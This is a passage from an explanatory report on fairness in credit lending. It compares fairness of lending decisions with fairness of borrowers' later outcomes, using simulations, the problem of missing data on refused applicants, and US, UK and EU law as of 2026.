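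If a one-off grant gave everyone in group A a high score, the share would still drift back to one half over time. Cheaper credit that made repayment more likely every year would change the long-run share. Rateike and colleagues still see value in one-off help because it can make lending fairer before the long-run state is reached, and they suggest that either a government or the bank could pay for it.

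If no policy leads to the chosen state, no other sequence of approval decisions could keep the groups there either, assuming the model is right. The lender or the government then has to change the target or something other than approvals. In one simulation, advising refused applicants on how to become eligible raised the long-run share of likely repayers who got loans from about 81% to about 94%.

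These simulations mainly targeted equal opportunity, which is decision fairness applied to the long-run state. The method can also target equal score distributions. On the 2003 credit scores, the policy reached the long-run state that Rateike and colleagues intended, but they had assumed how scores respond to loans, including that a default leaves the score unchanged.

Another test used criminal records, with later years filled in by simulation, to see what happens when the policymaker has to estimate how people move between states. With records on 5,278 people, the long-run opportunity gap was 0.07, compared with a target of 0.01. Updating the policy with new data over ten further rounds reduced the gap to about 0.01. A mortgage lender can't update its policy that easily, because some loans last 30 years.

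### The applicants a lender refused

All these methods depend on knowing how loans would turn out for different people, but lenders have no repayment data on the people they refused. In the records that *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses, the American online lender LendingClub issued 53,367 loans in 2012 and rejected 337,277 applications, so repayment is unknown for 86% of the total. The company also recorded credit scores and loan amounts differently for the two groups, which makes it harder to use the issued loans to predict how the rejected applicants would have repaid.

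Statistical corrections can't always make up for the missing repayment data on rejected applicants. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyzes data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, 169 of whom defaulted. It almost exactly reproduces an earlier analysis that adjusted for the rejected applicants, but concludes that the data can't determine the bias this adjustment is meant to correct.

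Checking fairness only among approved applicants can be useless. Equal opportunity compares the share of would-be repayers in each group who get a loan, and among approved applicants that share is always 100%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that a lender who measures the gap between groups this way will always find it to be zero. In the paper's lending simulation, three programs that tried to be fair on this basis ended with true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, compared with 0.38 for a program that ignored fairness.

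The paper's own method predicts whether each refused applicant would have repaid to estimate the gap. Errors in those predictions affect the estimate more when the lender refuses more people. If the lender refuses half of group A and the method overestimates those applicants' repayment rate by 10 percentage points, its estimate for the whole group will be 5 points too high.

The method keeps the errors small by giving extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused ones. If the lender has approved one in ten people with a score of 580, each approved borrower represents several who were refused. This works only if the lender has approved some applicants of every kind, so the method also rewards the program for approving some applicants it would normally refuse.

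In the lending simulation, this reduced the gap to 0.03, about the same as for a program given everyone's true ability to repay. But starting with 1,000 units of money, the lender gained only 246, compared with 625 under the profit-seeking program. The target was again a rule about decisions, so the simulation doesn't show that the method can equalise borrowers' results.

The problem is harder when applicants change in response to a lender's model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that training the next model only on approved applicants can then optimize it for the wrong goal. It suggests also using the details on refused applicants' forms, which the lender already has.

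### What a lender would have to measure

A lender can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but it could find out what happened to their credit scores, because credit bureaus keep files on most of them. This is an advantage of aiming at credit scores. The study of British payday loans used credit files to follow refused applicants.

But later scores alone don't show what effect a loan had, because the people who take a loan may already be improving, as they were in the St. Louis trial. To measure the effect, a lender needs chance to play some part in who gets a loan, at least near its cutoff. The standard credit datasets lack this randomness. Palit and colleagues point out that these datasets are snapshots taken under a single lending rule, with no repeated applications.

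In the third band of the example, the expected gain is 7.5 points, but each borrower either gains 75 or loses 150, so a small trial would reveal little. Measuring the average to within 7.5 points with 95% confidence would take about 730 borrowers, even if nothing else affected their scores. About 220 of them would default, and the lender would lose about 360 on the trial, which is more than it earns from all 1,000 applicants. A large bank could afford this loss more easily than a small one, but just as many borrowers would default. Palit and colleagues argue for simulation partly because testing a rule that the lender expects to fail would be hard to defend ethically.

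The lender would also need to know about applicants' other debts, which were a better predictor than starting scores of who gained and who lost in St. Louis. And it would need to know which group each applicant belongs to, but it may not have that information or may not be legally allowed to use it.

### Who would bear the lost profit?

In the four-band example, getting the best result for group A costs the lender 10 of its 345 in profit, or about 3%. If it could pass this cost on to everyone who repays, each would pay about 1.7% more interest, or 41 cents on a $25 charge. Acting on the gap costs much more. Just stopping it from widening takes two thirds of the lender's profit for that round, and in the wealth simulation the lender with the fixed penalty gave up a third of its profit.

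Investment might eventually pay for itself, but Jabbari and Wang note that the lender must be able to absorb the early losses. It must also keep its customers. Other lenders can see a repaid loan in a borrower's credit file. If a rival makes a cheaper offer to the seven borrowers who repaid, the first lender is left with its loss of 5, and the rival gets seven better customers without sharing that loss. The borrowers would be better off, but every lender would have a reason to wait for another to invest first. The model has only one lender, so it doesn't include this problem.

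A non-profit lender might accept the cost. Rateike and colleagues give the example of one that needs only enough profit to keep its programme going. A government could also pay an ordinary lender 0.5 for each loan in the third band, so that the lender would be no worse off. But the government would have to pay only for loans that are likely to help the borrower, because a subsidy large enough to cover the bottom band would fund loans that lower borrowers' scores by 60 points on average.

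## Does lending law look at the decision or the result?

Most of the lending rules discussed so far set a different cutoff for each group. In the United States, a lender that did this by race or sex would probably be breaking the law, even if it meant to help the group with lower scores. American fair-lending law mainly covers how lenders decide and what terms they offer. Some other laws address whether a loan is likely to harm the borrower, but most of them protect individual borrowers and don't compare groups.

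### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The main American statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds. The Act applies to every aspect of a credit transaction. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists examples of these aspects, including standards of creditworthiness, refusals, servicing, collection and changes to an existing loan.

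The Act therefore covers the whole life of a loan, but only the lender's conduct. For example, a lender violates it by pursuing Black borrowers who are behind on payments more aggressively than white borrowers who are equally behind. If the lender treats both groups identically, it doesn't violate the Act even when more of the Black borrowers default because more of them have lost their jobs.

*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait, such as refusing a woman a loan that a man with the same finances would get. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral rule that excludes one group more often or costs it more, without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board added it, as the "effects test", to Regulation B, which implements ECOA.

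The official commentary on Regulation B used to give the example of a lender that requires a minimum income for an overdraft. This rule may lead the lender to refuse women more often than men, but the lender could defend it by showing that income is related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* quotes the old definition, under which a practice also had to meet a business need that a practice with less unequal results couldn't reasonably meet equally well.

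### What the effects test measures

The effects considered under the disparate impact test are usually approvals and prices. When the CFPB removed the test from Regulation B in April 2026, it described the possible harm to consumers as more refusals and higher prices (CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026)). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces ECOA, objects to what it calls ["race-based analysis of outcomes"]. In its recent cases against car dealers, those outcomes were the prices that different groups paid, which are part of the decision as this report defines it.

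The four-band example shows how much this can differ from outcome fairness. The table assumes 100 applicants from group A and 900 from group B.

| Lending rule | Same cutoff for both groups? | Approval rate, A and B | A's rate as a share of B's | Average score change, A | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-maximising | Yes | 20% and 70% | 29% | +9.4 | 345 |
| Lower cutoff for everyone | Yes | 40% and 90% | 44% | +10.9 | 245 |
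| Lower cutoff for group A only | No | 40% and 70% | 57% | +10.9 | 335 |
| Equal approval rates | No | 70% and 70% | 100% | −7.1 | 275 |

Under a rule of thumb from employment law, a ratio below 80% between two groups' approval rates is a sign of disparate impact. The first three lending rules produce ratios below 80%, yet they raise group A's average score. Equal approval rates is the only rule that meets the 80% threshold, and it lowers group A's average score.

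A low ratio wouldn't decide a case by itself. The profit-maximising lender would argue that its cutoff reflects who repays. Someone challenging the cutoff could propose a lower one for everyone, but that would reduce the lender's profit from 345 to 245, so a court probably wouldn't consider it an equally good alternative.

Searching for alternative models can still help borrowers. If a lender finds a model that predicts repayment just as well but rejects fewer applicants in group A who would repay, both approvals and results can improve. The evidence on thin credit files suggests that this is possible. The CFPB expects lenders to save money by doing less of this testing, including less evaluation of alternative lending strategies. It also acknowledges that it lacks the data to estimate how many consumers would be worse off.

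American discrimination law comes closest to judging results in cases of "reverse redlining", in which a lender targets minority borrowers with harmful loans. In *Hargraves v. Capital City Mortgage* (2000), a federal court in Washington, D.C. allowed such claims under ECOA and the Fair Housing Act. The plaintiffs accused the lender of making loans without regard to whether borrowers could repay them. Comparing approval rates would not have revealed this, because the complaint was about loans the lender had approved. But the plaintiffs still had to connect the harm to race, not just show that the loans were bad.

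### Why separate cutoffs are legally risky

Regulation B allows a credit-scoring system to use age, as long as age doesn't count against elderly applicants. According to the CFPB's official interpretation, the system may not use any other protected trait as a variable.

In the simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, one of the fairer rules had a cutoff of about 580 for Black applicants and 600 for white applicants. A Black applicant with a score of 590 would get a loan, but a white applicant with the same score would be refused because of race. ECOA protects "any applicant", so the white applicant could sue. The lender's good intentions would be a weak defence because it would have used race deliberately.

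The same simulation's profit-maximising lender would also have legal trouble. Its cutoffs were about 655 for Black applicants and 600 for white applicants, so it would refuse a Black applicant with a score of 620 but approve a white applicant with the same score. A lender obeying the law would need a single cutoff, somewhere between the two. That lender would already approve some of the Black applicants the simulated lender refused, so the simulation probably overstates how much a fairness rule would change a lawful lender's decisions.

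Using a stand-in for race is also legally risky. The 2026 version of the commentary still prohibits lenders from designing or applying neutral criteria as proxies with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected trait. Lowering the cutoff in certain ZIP codes to approve more of group A could therefore be disparate treatment. A lender takes less legal risk if it adds rent payments to its model because they predict repayment, even if this helps one group more.

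A single lower cutoff avoids the problem but costs the lender more. In the table, both of the middle rules give group A its best result. The lender gives up 10 in profit by lowering the cutoff for group A alone and 100 by lowering it for everyone, because it then also lends at a loss to 180 people in group B. Those loans do raise group B's average slightly.

Lenders may also not know who belongs to which group. Regulation B limits the collection of protected information, although mortgage lenders must record race and sex for monitoring. Other lenders and regulators often estimate race from a person's surname and address. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* criticises this method because its error rates are high for minorities. Such errors can also hide real gaps between groups, as they did in VantageScore's ZIP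 code analysis.

### Special purpose credit programs

ECOA has an exception for *special purpose credit programs*, which once let lenders do openly much of what the models require. Such a program offers credit to a group with a particular social need, and the lender may refuse people outside the group. A for-profit lender had to write a plan identifying the group and showing that its members probably wouldn't get the credit under the lender's normal standards, or would get it on worse terms. The plan could limit the program to people of a certain race or sex.

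Few lenders used these programs until federal agencies began encouraging them in 2021 and 2022. In 2023, the government-backed mortgage companies bought about 15,000 mortgages made through the programs, or 0.8% of their purchases. A consumer group told the CFPB that the companies had bought 57,282 of these mortgages between 2022 and 2024 and paid about $81.9 million in subsidies, or roughly $1,430 per loan.

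The CFPB's 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for special purpose credit programs. They may still use other protected traits, such as age, but only with evidence for each participant that the trait would otherwise have kept that person from getting the credit. Programs must now serve people who wouldn't otherwise get the credit at all, which appears to rule out programs that only offer better rates to people who already qualify.

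The agencies have also withdrawn their earlier encouragement of special purpose credit programs. The CFPB rescinded its advisory opinion on June 17, 2026. In August, seven agencies, including the CFPB and the Justice Department, withdrew their joint 2022 statement through the *Interagency Rescission of the Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026). The Federal Reserve withdrew the same guidance separately, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

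A lender can still design a program around low income or a lack of credit history. ECOA also has exceptions for programs that the law expressly authorises for disadvantaged people and for certain non-profit programs. But even the old rules on for-profit programs defined need by who would be refused credit or charged more, so a lender could meet that standard without checking whether its borrowers later became better off.

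### Where American law stands in December 2026

The CFPB's rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's critical account, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Regulation B now states that ECOA doesn't provide for the effects test. Disparate treatment remains illegal.

The CFPB's argument depends on the wording of ECOA. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that law makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB argues that ECOA has no comparable phrase about effects. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and to almost fifty years of regulation based on it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact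 claims. The dispute is over what Congress authorised, so evidence about whether loans help borrowers can't settle it.

Other federal agencies have sided with the CFPB. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination. The FTC announced on August 7 that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims of any kind (Husch Blackwell, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*). It also stopped monitoring and enforcing three earlier settlements with car dealers, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

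Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), filed in Washington on May 27, argues that the rule abandons fifty years of consistent authority. The other plaintiffs are the advocacy group Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Either court could reject the CFPB's reading of the statute, since judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation.

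Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own disparate-impact laws. Illinois has added disparate impact to its rules on loans and credit cards, effective January 1, 2027 (Orrick, *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions*, 2026). So a national lender can't safely stop testing its models for disparate impact, although it may have less reason to test car loans or credit cards in states without such a law.

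California's AB 801 became law on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 801* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 801 (Bonta)* (2026) analyses the June version, which required the state to examine banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders at least every four years for compliance with discrimination laws. These examinations make unfair decisions more likely to be noticed, but they don't add a new standard for borrowers' results.

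In May 2026 the CFPB removed prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Researchers could still compare how often lenders approve different groups, but would find it harder to tell whether approved firms got equally good terms.

### Can the borrower repay?

After the housing bust, Congress required mortgage lenders to consider how each loan would turn out for the borrower. Since 2014, the American *ability-to-repay* rule has required lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith judgement, for most home loans, that the borrower can afford the loan. They must consider factors including income or assets, employment, existing debts and credit history, and check the information against reliable records.

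The rule protects the individual borrower and doesn't compare groups, so a lender can comply even if it approves 70% of one group and 20% of another. The rule may widen that gap if one group has lower incomes or more debt. But it also makes lenders look at existing debts, which the simple credit-score model leaves out.

The ability-to-repay rule requires lenders to make a reasonable forecast of whether a borrower can repay. Under its official commentary, an unexpected job loss after closing doesn't make the lender's original judgement unreasonable, but a default very soon after closing can be evidence that it was. The recession that hit Black and Hispanic homeowners harder could therefore have produced unequal foreclosure rates even if every lender had followed the rule. A borrower facing foreclosure can use a violation to reduce what they owe, but lenders get strong legal protection for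 "qualified mortgages", which have limited fees and can't include features such as interest-only payments.

Borrowers have less protection on other loans. The CFPB adopted a similar affordability requirement for payday lenders in 2017, then revoked it in 2020 before lenders had to comply. The general federal ban on unfair business practices applies to many lenders, and it covers a practice only if it injures consumers or is likely to. For a few years, the FTC used the ban to challenge differences in the average prices that groups paid for cars. The FTC ended that use in its August statement and now applies the ban only as a consumer-protection rule.

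### The UK's duty to monitor outcomes

Britain has the clearest rule about results. Its Consumer Duty, which began to apply in July 2023, requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm, offer fair value, communicate clearly and provide adequate support throughout the life of a product. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also requires firms to monitor their customers' outcomes.

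As well as protecting individual borrowers, the Duty requires firms to check whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others from the same product, and to act if they find a problem. FCA guidance mentions customers in vulnerable circumstances and those who share protected traits such as race or sex. If a lender approved two groups at the same rate but one fell behind on payments far more often, the lender would have to investigate.

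Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, a lender wouldn't have to make results equal. The FCA accepts that some customers will have bad outcomes even when a firm has behaved properly, and the Duty doesn't limit gaps in defaults or credit scores. Lenders also choose many of their own measures. A lender that counts only repayments on its own loans could miss the harm found in the British payday study, where borrowers fell behind on other debts.

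A separate British rule addresses that danger for each borrower by requiring firms to consider, before lending, whether the customer could repay without borrowing more, missing other required payments or significantly harming their finances. This test is much closer to the harms researchers observed than one based only on whether the lender gets its money back. The payday study covers loans made before the FCA took over consumer credit regulation, so it doesn't show how well the current rules work.

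Borrowers can't sue a firm simply for breaching the Consumer Duty. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service about their own treatment, but the firm and the FCA are mainly responsible for finding patterns across thousands of customers.

### The EU's credit and AI rules

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, says that national rules implementing it must apply from November 20, 2026. Lenders must assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. They may lend only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the loan's terms.

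The directive, too, mainly protects individuals. It bans discrimination in access to credit, but its affordability test doesn't require lenders to compare groups' later results. The test does limit what a lender could do to equalise approvals. In the four-band example, reaching a 70% approval rate in group A means lending to people with a 40% chance of repaying. A lender would probably struggle to describe them as likely to meet the terms, though the directive sets no numerical threshold.

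Under the directive, a borrower assessed by automated processing can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision. The directive also requires lenders to have policies for reasonable forbearance, such as changing the payment schedule, before they start enforcement. Forbearance could matter more than the approval rule for a borrower who was a good risk when the loan was made but later lost a job.

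The EU's AI Act adds rules for the scoring system itself. It classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud. Developers will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and monitor the system after release. Lenders will have to arrange human oversight and, before first using the system, assess which groups it is likely to affect and how it could harm them.

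These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027, The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties concern both individuals and groups, but they don't require a lender to follow borrowers' finances after the loan or to narrow the gap between groups' results. A lender could document an accurate, well-supervised scoring system and still find, a few years later, that one group's borrowers had defaulted much more often.

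## Which should count, the fairness of the decision or of the result?

Lending law is mostly about decisions, but that doesn't settle whether decisions are what should matter. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) draws on a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. In a fair lottery, any result is fair because the draw was fair. When people share a cake, they already agree that equal slices are fair, and they look for a procedure that produces them, such as having the person who cuts choose last. Defenders of decision fairness treat lending more like the lottery, while defenders of outcome fairness treat it more like the cake.

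### Arguments for judging the decision

A lender chooses whom to approve but cannot control who later falls ill or loses a job. It would be strange to say that a mortgage that was fair in 2006 became unfair in 2009 because the borrower lost their job in a recession.

But besides deciding whom to approve, lenders set the price and size of the loan and decide whether to give a late borrower more time. They can also foresee average results. In the four-band example, a lender that approves 70% of group A expects 38% of those borrowers to default. It needs that figure to work out its own profit, so it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the defaults. Lenders are less able to foresee how much a default or a repayment will change those borrowers' lives.

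A second argument is that lenders owe equal treatment to individuals, not to groups. When the lender approves 70% of both groups, it refuses applicants in group B who have a 70% chance of repaying and lends to applicants in group A who have a 40% chance. A refused applicant in group B could reasonably object that the decision depended on other people's results.

It is hard to say which applicants are alike. Schwöbel and Remmers point out that treating similar people similarly requires a measure of similarity, and that choosing one is a moral judgement. If two people have the same score, but one kept up payments with help from wealthy parents and the other did so alone, a lender that treats them identically has made a moral judgement, possibly the right one, that the difference doesn't matter.

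Judging fairness by results can also become paternalistic. Liu and colleagues' outcome-based rule avoids lending to people who are unlikely to benefit. In group A's bottom band, 24 of the 60 people would repay, and an adult who understands the odds may still want the loan.

This objection applies only when the lender would otherwise make the loan. An ordinary lender can refuse applicants in the bottom band because it loses money on them. The high-cost lender described earlier would profit from them, so it would be refusing them for their own sake. It could instead tell applicants that six in ten borrowers like them default, and let them choose. A regulator that bans such loans overrides more people's choices than one lender does, so it needs better evidence of harm. The British payday study provides some, at least for the loans of that period.

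Finally, results are uncertain and slow to appear. A default can stay on a credit file for seven years, and a mortgage can last for thirty. This is a good reason not to blame a lender for everything that happens to its borrowers, but a weaker reason to ignore results it could have predicted when it made the loan. Lenders already lend on the basis of forecasts, since they also wait years to find out whether they will be repaid.

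### Arguments for judging the result

Suppose a lender knew exactly who would repay. In the four-band example, it would approve 55.5 of every 100 people in group A and 81.5 in group B, and nobody would default. Both groups would do better than under any of the one-round rules considered so far, with average gains of 41.6 and 61.1 points. The lender would also satisfy equal opportunity, because it would approve everyone who would repay. But the gap between the groups would widen by 19.5 points.

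Schwöbel and Remmers describe an argument by Eidelson that even perfectly accurate decisions can be unfair when they build on existing inequality between groups. Wealthy people can repay more easily because they have other income if an investment fails. A lender that approves only them will make few mistakes, but people from poorer families will never get the loan that might have let them start a business. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) makes a similar criticism of what he calls formal algorithmic fairness, which considers only the inputs and outputs of a single decision. Using risk scores before criminal trials in the United States as his case study, he argues that reforms that look fair by this standard can reproduce injustice.

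One reply is that a lender didn't cause the injustice and isn't the right institution to repair it. Another is that a loan is a debt, so lending to someone whom discrimination has left short of money doesn't repair the damage, and a default adds to it.

As the second reply shows, people who want results to count disagree about how much to lend to the disadvantaged group. Those concerned about past injustice usually favor lending more, while those concerned about defaults may favor lending less. A policy of judging lenders by results therefore has to specify which results matter most.

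### Predatory inclusion

The best historical argument for considering more than access to credit comes from cases in which lenders stopped excluding Black Americans and began exploiting them. Seamster and Charron-Chénier (2017), in *Predatory Inclusion and Education Debt*, define *predatory inclusion* as offering Black households services they need on terms that reduce or eliminate the long-term benefit. In American survey data from 2001 to 2013, racial gaps in most kinds of debt peaked in 2007 and then returned to their earlier levels. The exception was education debt, which grew substantially for Black households relative to white ones. Differences in educational attainment didn't account for this growth.

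In *Race for Profit*, Taylor (2019) uses the idea to explain what followed redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. The Housing and Urban Development Act of 1968 was supposed to open home ownership to poor families. The government insured lenders' mortgages in inner cities and paid participating buyers' interest above 1%. By the end of the 1970s, the programmes had produced tens of thousands of foreclosures in Black communities.

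The New Republic's *A Dream of Homeownership, Undermined*, a review of the book, retells the story of Annie Jeminson, who bought a house in Detroit in 1971. The government had approved the house for mortgage insurance, and her broker had promised repairs. When she moved in with her three children, water ran down the walls, rats lived in the basement and there was no furnace. The seller had bought the house two months earlier for less than half what she paid.

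The insurance protected the lender, not the buyer. In the lending model, this is like reducing $L$, the lender's loss on a default, so that the lender's break-even point, $L/(1+L)$, falls towards zero. Lenders could also collect new fees when they foreclosed, so they could even profit from a default. According to Taylor, the industry targeted the Black women who were most likely to fall behind on their payments. A regulator counting approvals would have seen only progress, because lenders were approving people they had long refused.

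But access was only part of the problem. An investigation in Berkeley and Oakland found that sellers had charged poor families three to four times what old houses were worth. Another review, Metropolitics' *Black Homeownership Under Racial Capitalism*, highlights Taylor's argument that the programmes did damage because they were designed as partnerships with the property industry and failed to promote desegregation. Buyers had few alternatives because suburbs kept them out.

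A standard for decisions that covered the price and condition of the house would have caught much of this abuse at the time of sale. The history is therefore strong evidence against relying on approval rates alone, but weaker evidence against a broader standard of decision fairness. It also does not support a return to refusing loans, since exclusion from the suburbs was part of what made the buyers easy to exploit.

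### Is a credit score a measure of welfare?

Most of the models measure results by credit scores, which predict the risk to a lender but don't show whether a borrower is healthy, employed or adequately housed. Someone who misses a card payment to buy medicine loses points for what may have been the right choice.

Liu and colleagues note that many of their results also hold if the change in score stands for a change in well-being. The mathematics carries over, but the break-even point may not. Suppose that having the loan is worth $v$ points to the borrower, whether or not they repay, because it pays for something like a car to get to work. The expected change becomes

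$$\Delta = 75p - 150(1-p) + v.$$

At a 70% approval rate, group A's average score fell by 7.1 points. If each loan were worth just over 10 points to its borrower, that benefit would offset the drop. The active harm in the example therefore depends on treating a loan as worth almost nothing. Loans to the bottom band are harder to defend, because a borrower there would have to value the loan at 60 points to break even.

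Borrowers can reasonably value other things more than a score. According to Demos (2019), an American think tank, many Black families in the United States need to borrow to get a degree and the higher wages that come with it, even though the unequal burden of student debt helps maintain the racial wealth gap. A student who accepts a high risk of default for a chance at a profession isn't necessarily making a mistake. The same could be true of a family that takes that risk for a home near a good school.

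*Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kasy and Abebe, 2020) describes how economists value such preferences by finding the sum of money that a person would consider as good as getting the loan. This method respects the borrower's own priorities, but a desperate applicant might put a very high value on a payday loan that will leave them worse off within a year.

Averages cause a separate problem, whatever the measure. Group A's average score was highest at a 40% approval rate. Raising the rate from 20% to 40% adds 20 loans per 100 people, of which 14 are repaid and 6 default. The 14 borrowers who repay gain 1,050 points in total and the 6 who default lose 900, so the group's average rises by 1.5 points. But the extra loans do more harm than good if losing a point matters more than about 1.17 times as much as gaining one, which seems plausible, at least for people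 with little to fall back on.

### What do applicants deserve?

Unequal results may be acceptable if they reflect things for which people are responsible. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, express this idea as

$$u = a - d,$$

where $a$ is the benefit a person gets from a decision, $d$ is the benefit they ought to get given only what they are accountable for, and $u$ is the difference. Fairness then requires that people who deserve the same have the same prospects for $u$, whatever their race, sex or background.

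Different fairness rules follow from different assumptions about $d$. If everyone is equally deserving, the rule is equal approval rates. If only people who would repay deserve a loan, the rule is equalised odds. Both derivations count approval as the benefit. If the benefit is instead the change in credit score, equalised odds still gives would-be repayers in both groups the same chance of gaining 75 points, and would-be defaulters the same chance of losing 150. Any difference between the groups' average changes then comes from the share of each group that would repay.

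The dispute over unequal results is largely about whether people are responsible for how likely they are to repay. The American evidence that repayment depends partly on the county where someone grew up suggests that people aren't fully responsible, though their own choices may still matter.

A more demanding view, which Heidari and colleagues take from the economist John Roemer, compares each person with others from the same background. If women in a society get less schooling than men, the best-educated woman deserves the same prospects as the best-educated man, even if he has more years of education. For credit scores, this would mean giving equally ranked people in each group the same chance of a loan, which leads to equal approval rates. But the same loan can help one of these people and harm the other. In the four-band example, the 70th person out of 100 has a 40% chance of repaying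 in group A and an 85% chance in group B, so a loan would lower the expected score of the person in group A by 60 points and raise that of the person in group B by 41.

In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) ask when equal approval rates are morally justified. They borrow an example from Binns in which women have repaid less often than men. Lenders may have given men more time to pay, so that women's records understate their ability to repay, or more women than men may be single parents and find it harder to repay. One appealing rule is to require equal approval rates whenever groups are born with equal potential but measurement errors or injustice have made their repayment records differ.

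Hertweck and colleagues reject this rule using two imaginary cases. In the first, poverty caused by discrimination exposes one group to pollution, which makes a severe disease more common among its unborn children. A treatment cures the disease but causes recurrent migraines. If doctors can tell exactly who will be ill, they should treat only those children, even though this means treating more in one group. The higher disease rate results from injustice, but that does not justify equal treatment rates, which would leave a sick child untreated or give a healthy one migraines.

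The second case involves no injustice, but equal rates still seem right. After a flood, rescue drones save more people per trip in a crowded city than in the suburbs, where most of one group happens to live. Sending most of the drones to the city would save the most lives, but it would leave people in the suburbs with perhaps a tenth of the city residents' chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think a fair planner should give up some efficiency to make the chances more equal, though they admit this example is less robust than the first.

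A loan is more like the treatment than the rescue, because it can harm the person who gets it. So even if injustice caused a group's low scores, that alone doesn't justify equal approval rates. But lenders don't have the doctors' perfect test. When they refuse everyone in the bottom band, the 24 people who would have repaid have a real complaint, even if the refusal is best for the group on average.

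### Who gains, and who chooses the goal?

A rule that narrows the gap in approval rates between two groups may help neither group. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) study a standard program that learns to approve or refuse people. They gradually tighten a limit on how closely its decisions may follow group membership, and track each group's approvals. Suppose the program starts by approving 60% of one group and 70% of the other, and a stricter limit brings the rates to 55% and 56%. The gap has almost closed, but both groups get fewer approvals and the program makes more errors. Hu and Chen prove that always choosing the stricter limit can lead to results like this, and they found examples when they compared men and women in American census data.

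In their paper, a group is "worse off" if fewer of its members are approved, regardless of their results afterwards. In lending, fewer approvals can be good for a group if the refused applicants would have defaulted. But the four-band example has a similar case measured in credit scores. When group A makes up 70% of applicants, equal approval rates leave group A's average gain unchanged at 9.4 points, cut group B's from 37.9 to 12.8, and lower the lender's profit.

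Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. One response is to drop strict equality and make the worst-off group's result as good as possible. Heidari and colleagues propose doing this with a limit on errors. *Protecting the Protected Group* keeps equality but applies it to the groups' welfare instead of their approval rates.

Kasy and Abebe separate what the decision-maker cares about, such as repayment, from what the person cares about, such as income. They argue that the usual fairness rules permit any inequality that the decision-maker's goal can justify, cover only what happens within one system, and leave out inequality inside each group. They illustrate this with American criminal risk scores. If the scores had predicted reoffending perfectly, they would have met a common fairness test, but Black defendants would still have spent about 23 days longer in jail on average than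 white defendants. When the researchers instead adjusted the existing scores by race, the simulated gap was about 12 days. These estimates depend on the strong assumption that risk scores were effectively random among defendants with similar records.

Their method can also show how much a decision-maker would have to care about someone to justify a decision. Approving a borrower is worthwhile if

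$$\omega \times \text{borrower's expected gain} > \text{lender's expected loss},$$

where $\omega$ is the value placed on one point of the borrower's score. For the third band, the expected gain is 7.5 points and the loss is 0.5, so $\omega$ must be above 1/15 of the profit on a repaid loan. A lender that refuses these applicants is in effect valuing their scores at less than that. For the bottom band, no positive value of $\omega$ works, because the lender loses money and the borrower is expected to lose points. Someone who defends equal approval rates when they require such loans has to appeal to something other than credit scores, such as the worth of the loan itself.

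Fairness rules also benefit only some people. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) applies a related method to the 2003 credit scores and finds that the rules give weight only to people whose scores are within a limited range of the profit-maximising cutoff. Applicants far below the cutoff don't benefit from a slightly fairer rule.

Kasy and Abebe argue that who sets $\omega$ in these calculations is a question of power, since whoever controls the data and the algorithm usually chooses the algorithm's goal. Borrowers rarely have a say in whether a lender counts profit, credit scores or anything else.

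### Combining the two

The two kinds of fairness don't always conflict. Under the single lower cutoff described earlier, set at the borrower's break-even point, applicants with the same score get the same decision, and both groups' average scores rise as much as one round of lending allows, by 10.9 and 39.4 points. That cutoff cost the lender 100 of its 345 in profit. A single cutoff works for both groups here because the example assumes a calibrated score. If the same score means a higher risk of default in one group, a single cutoff can't be best for both.

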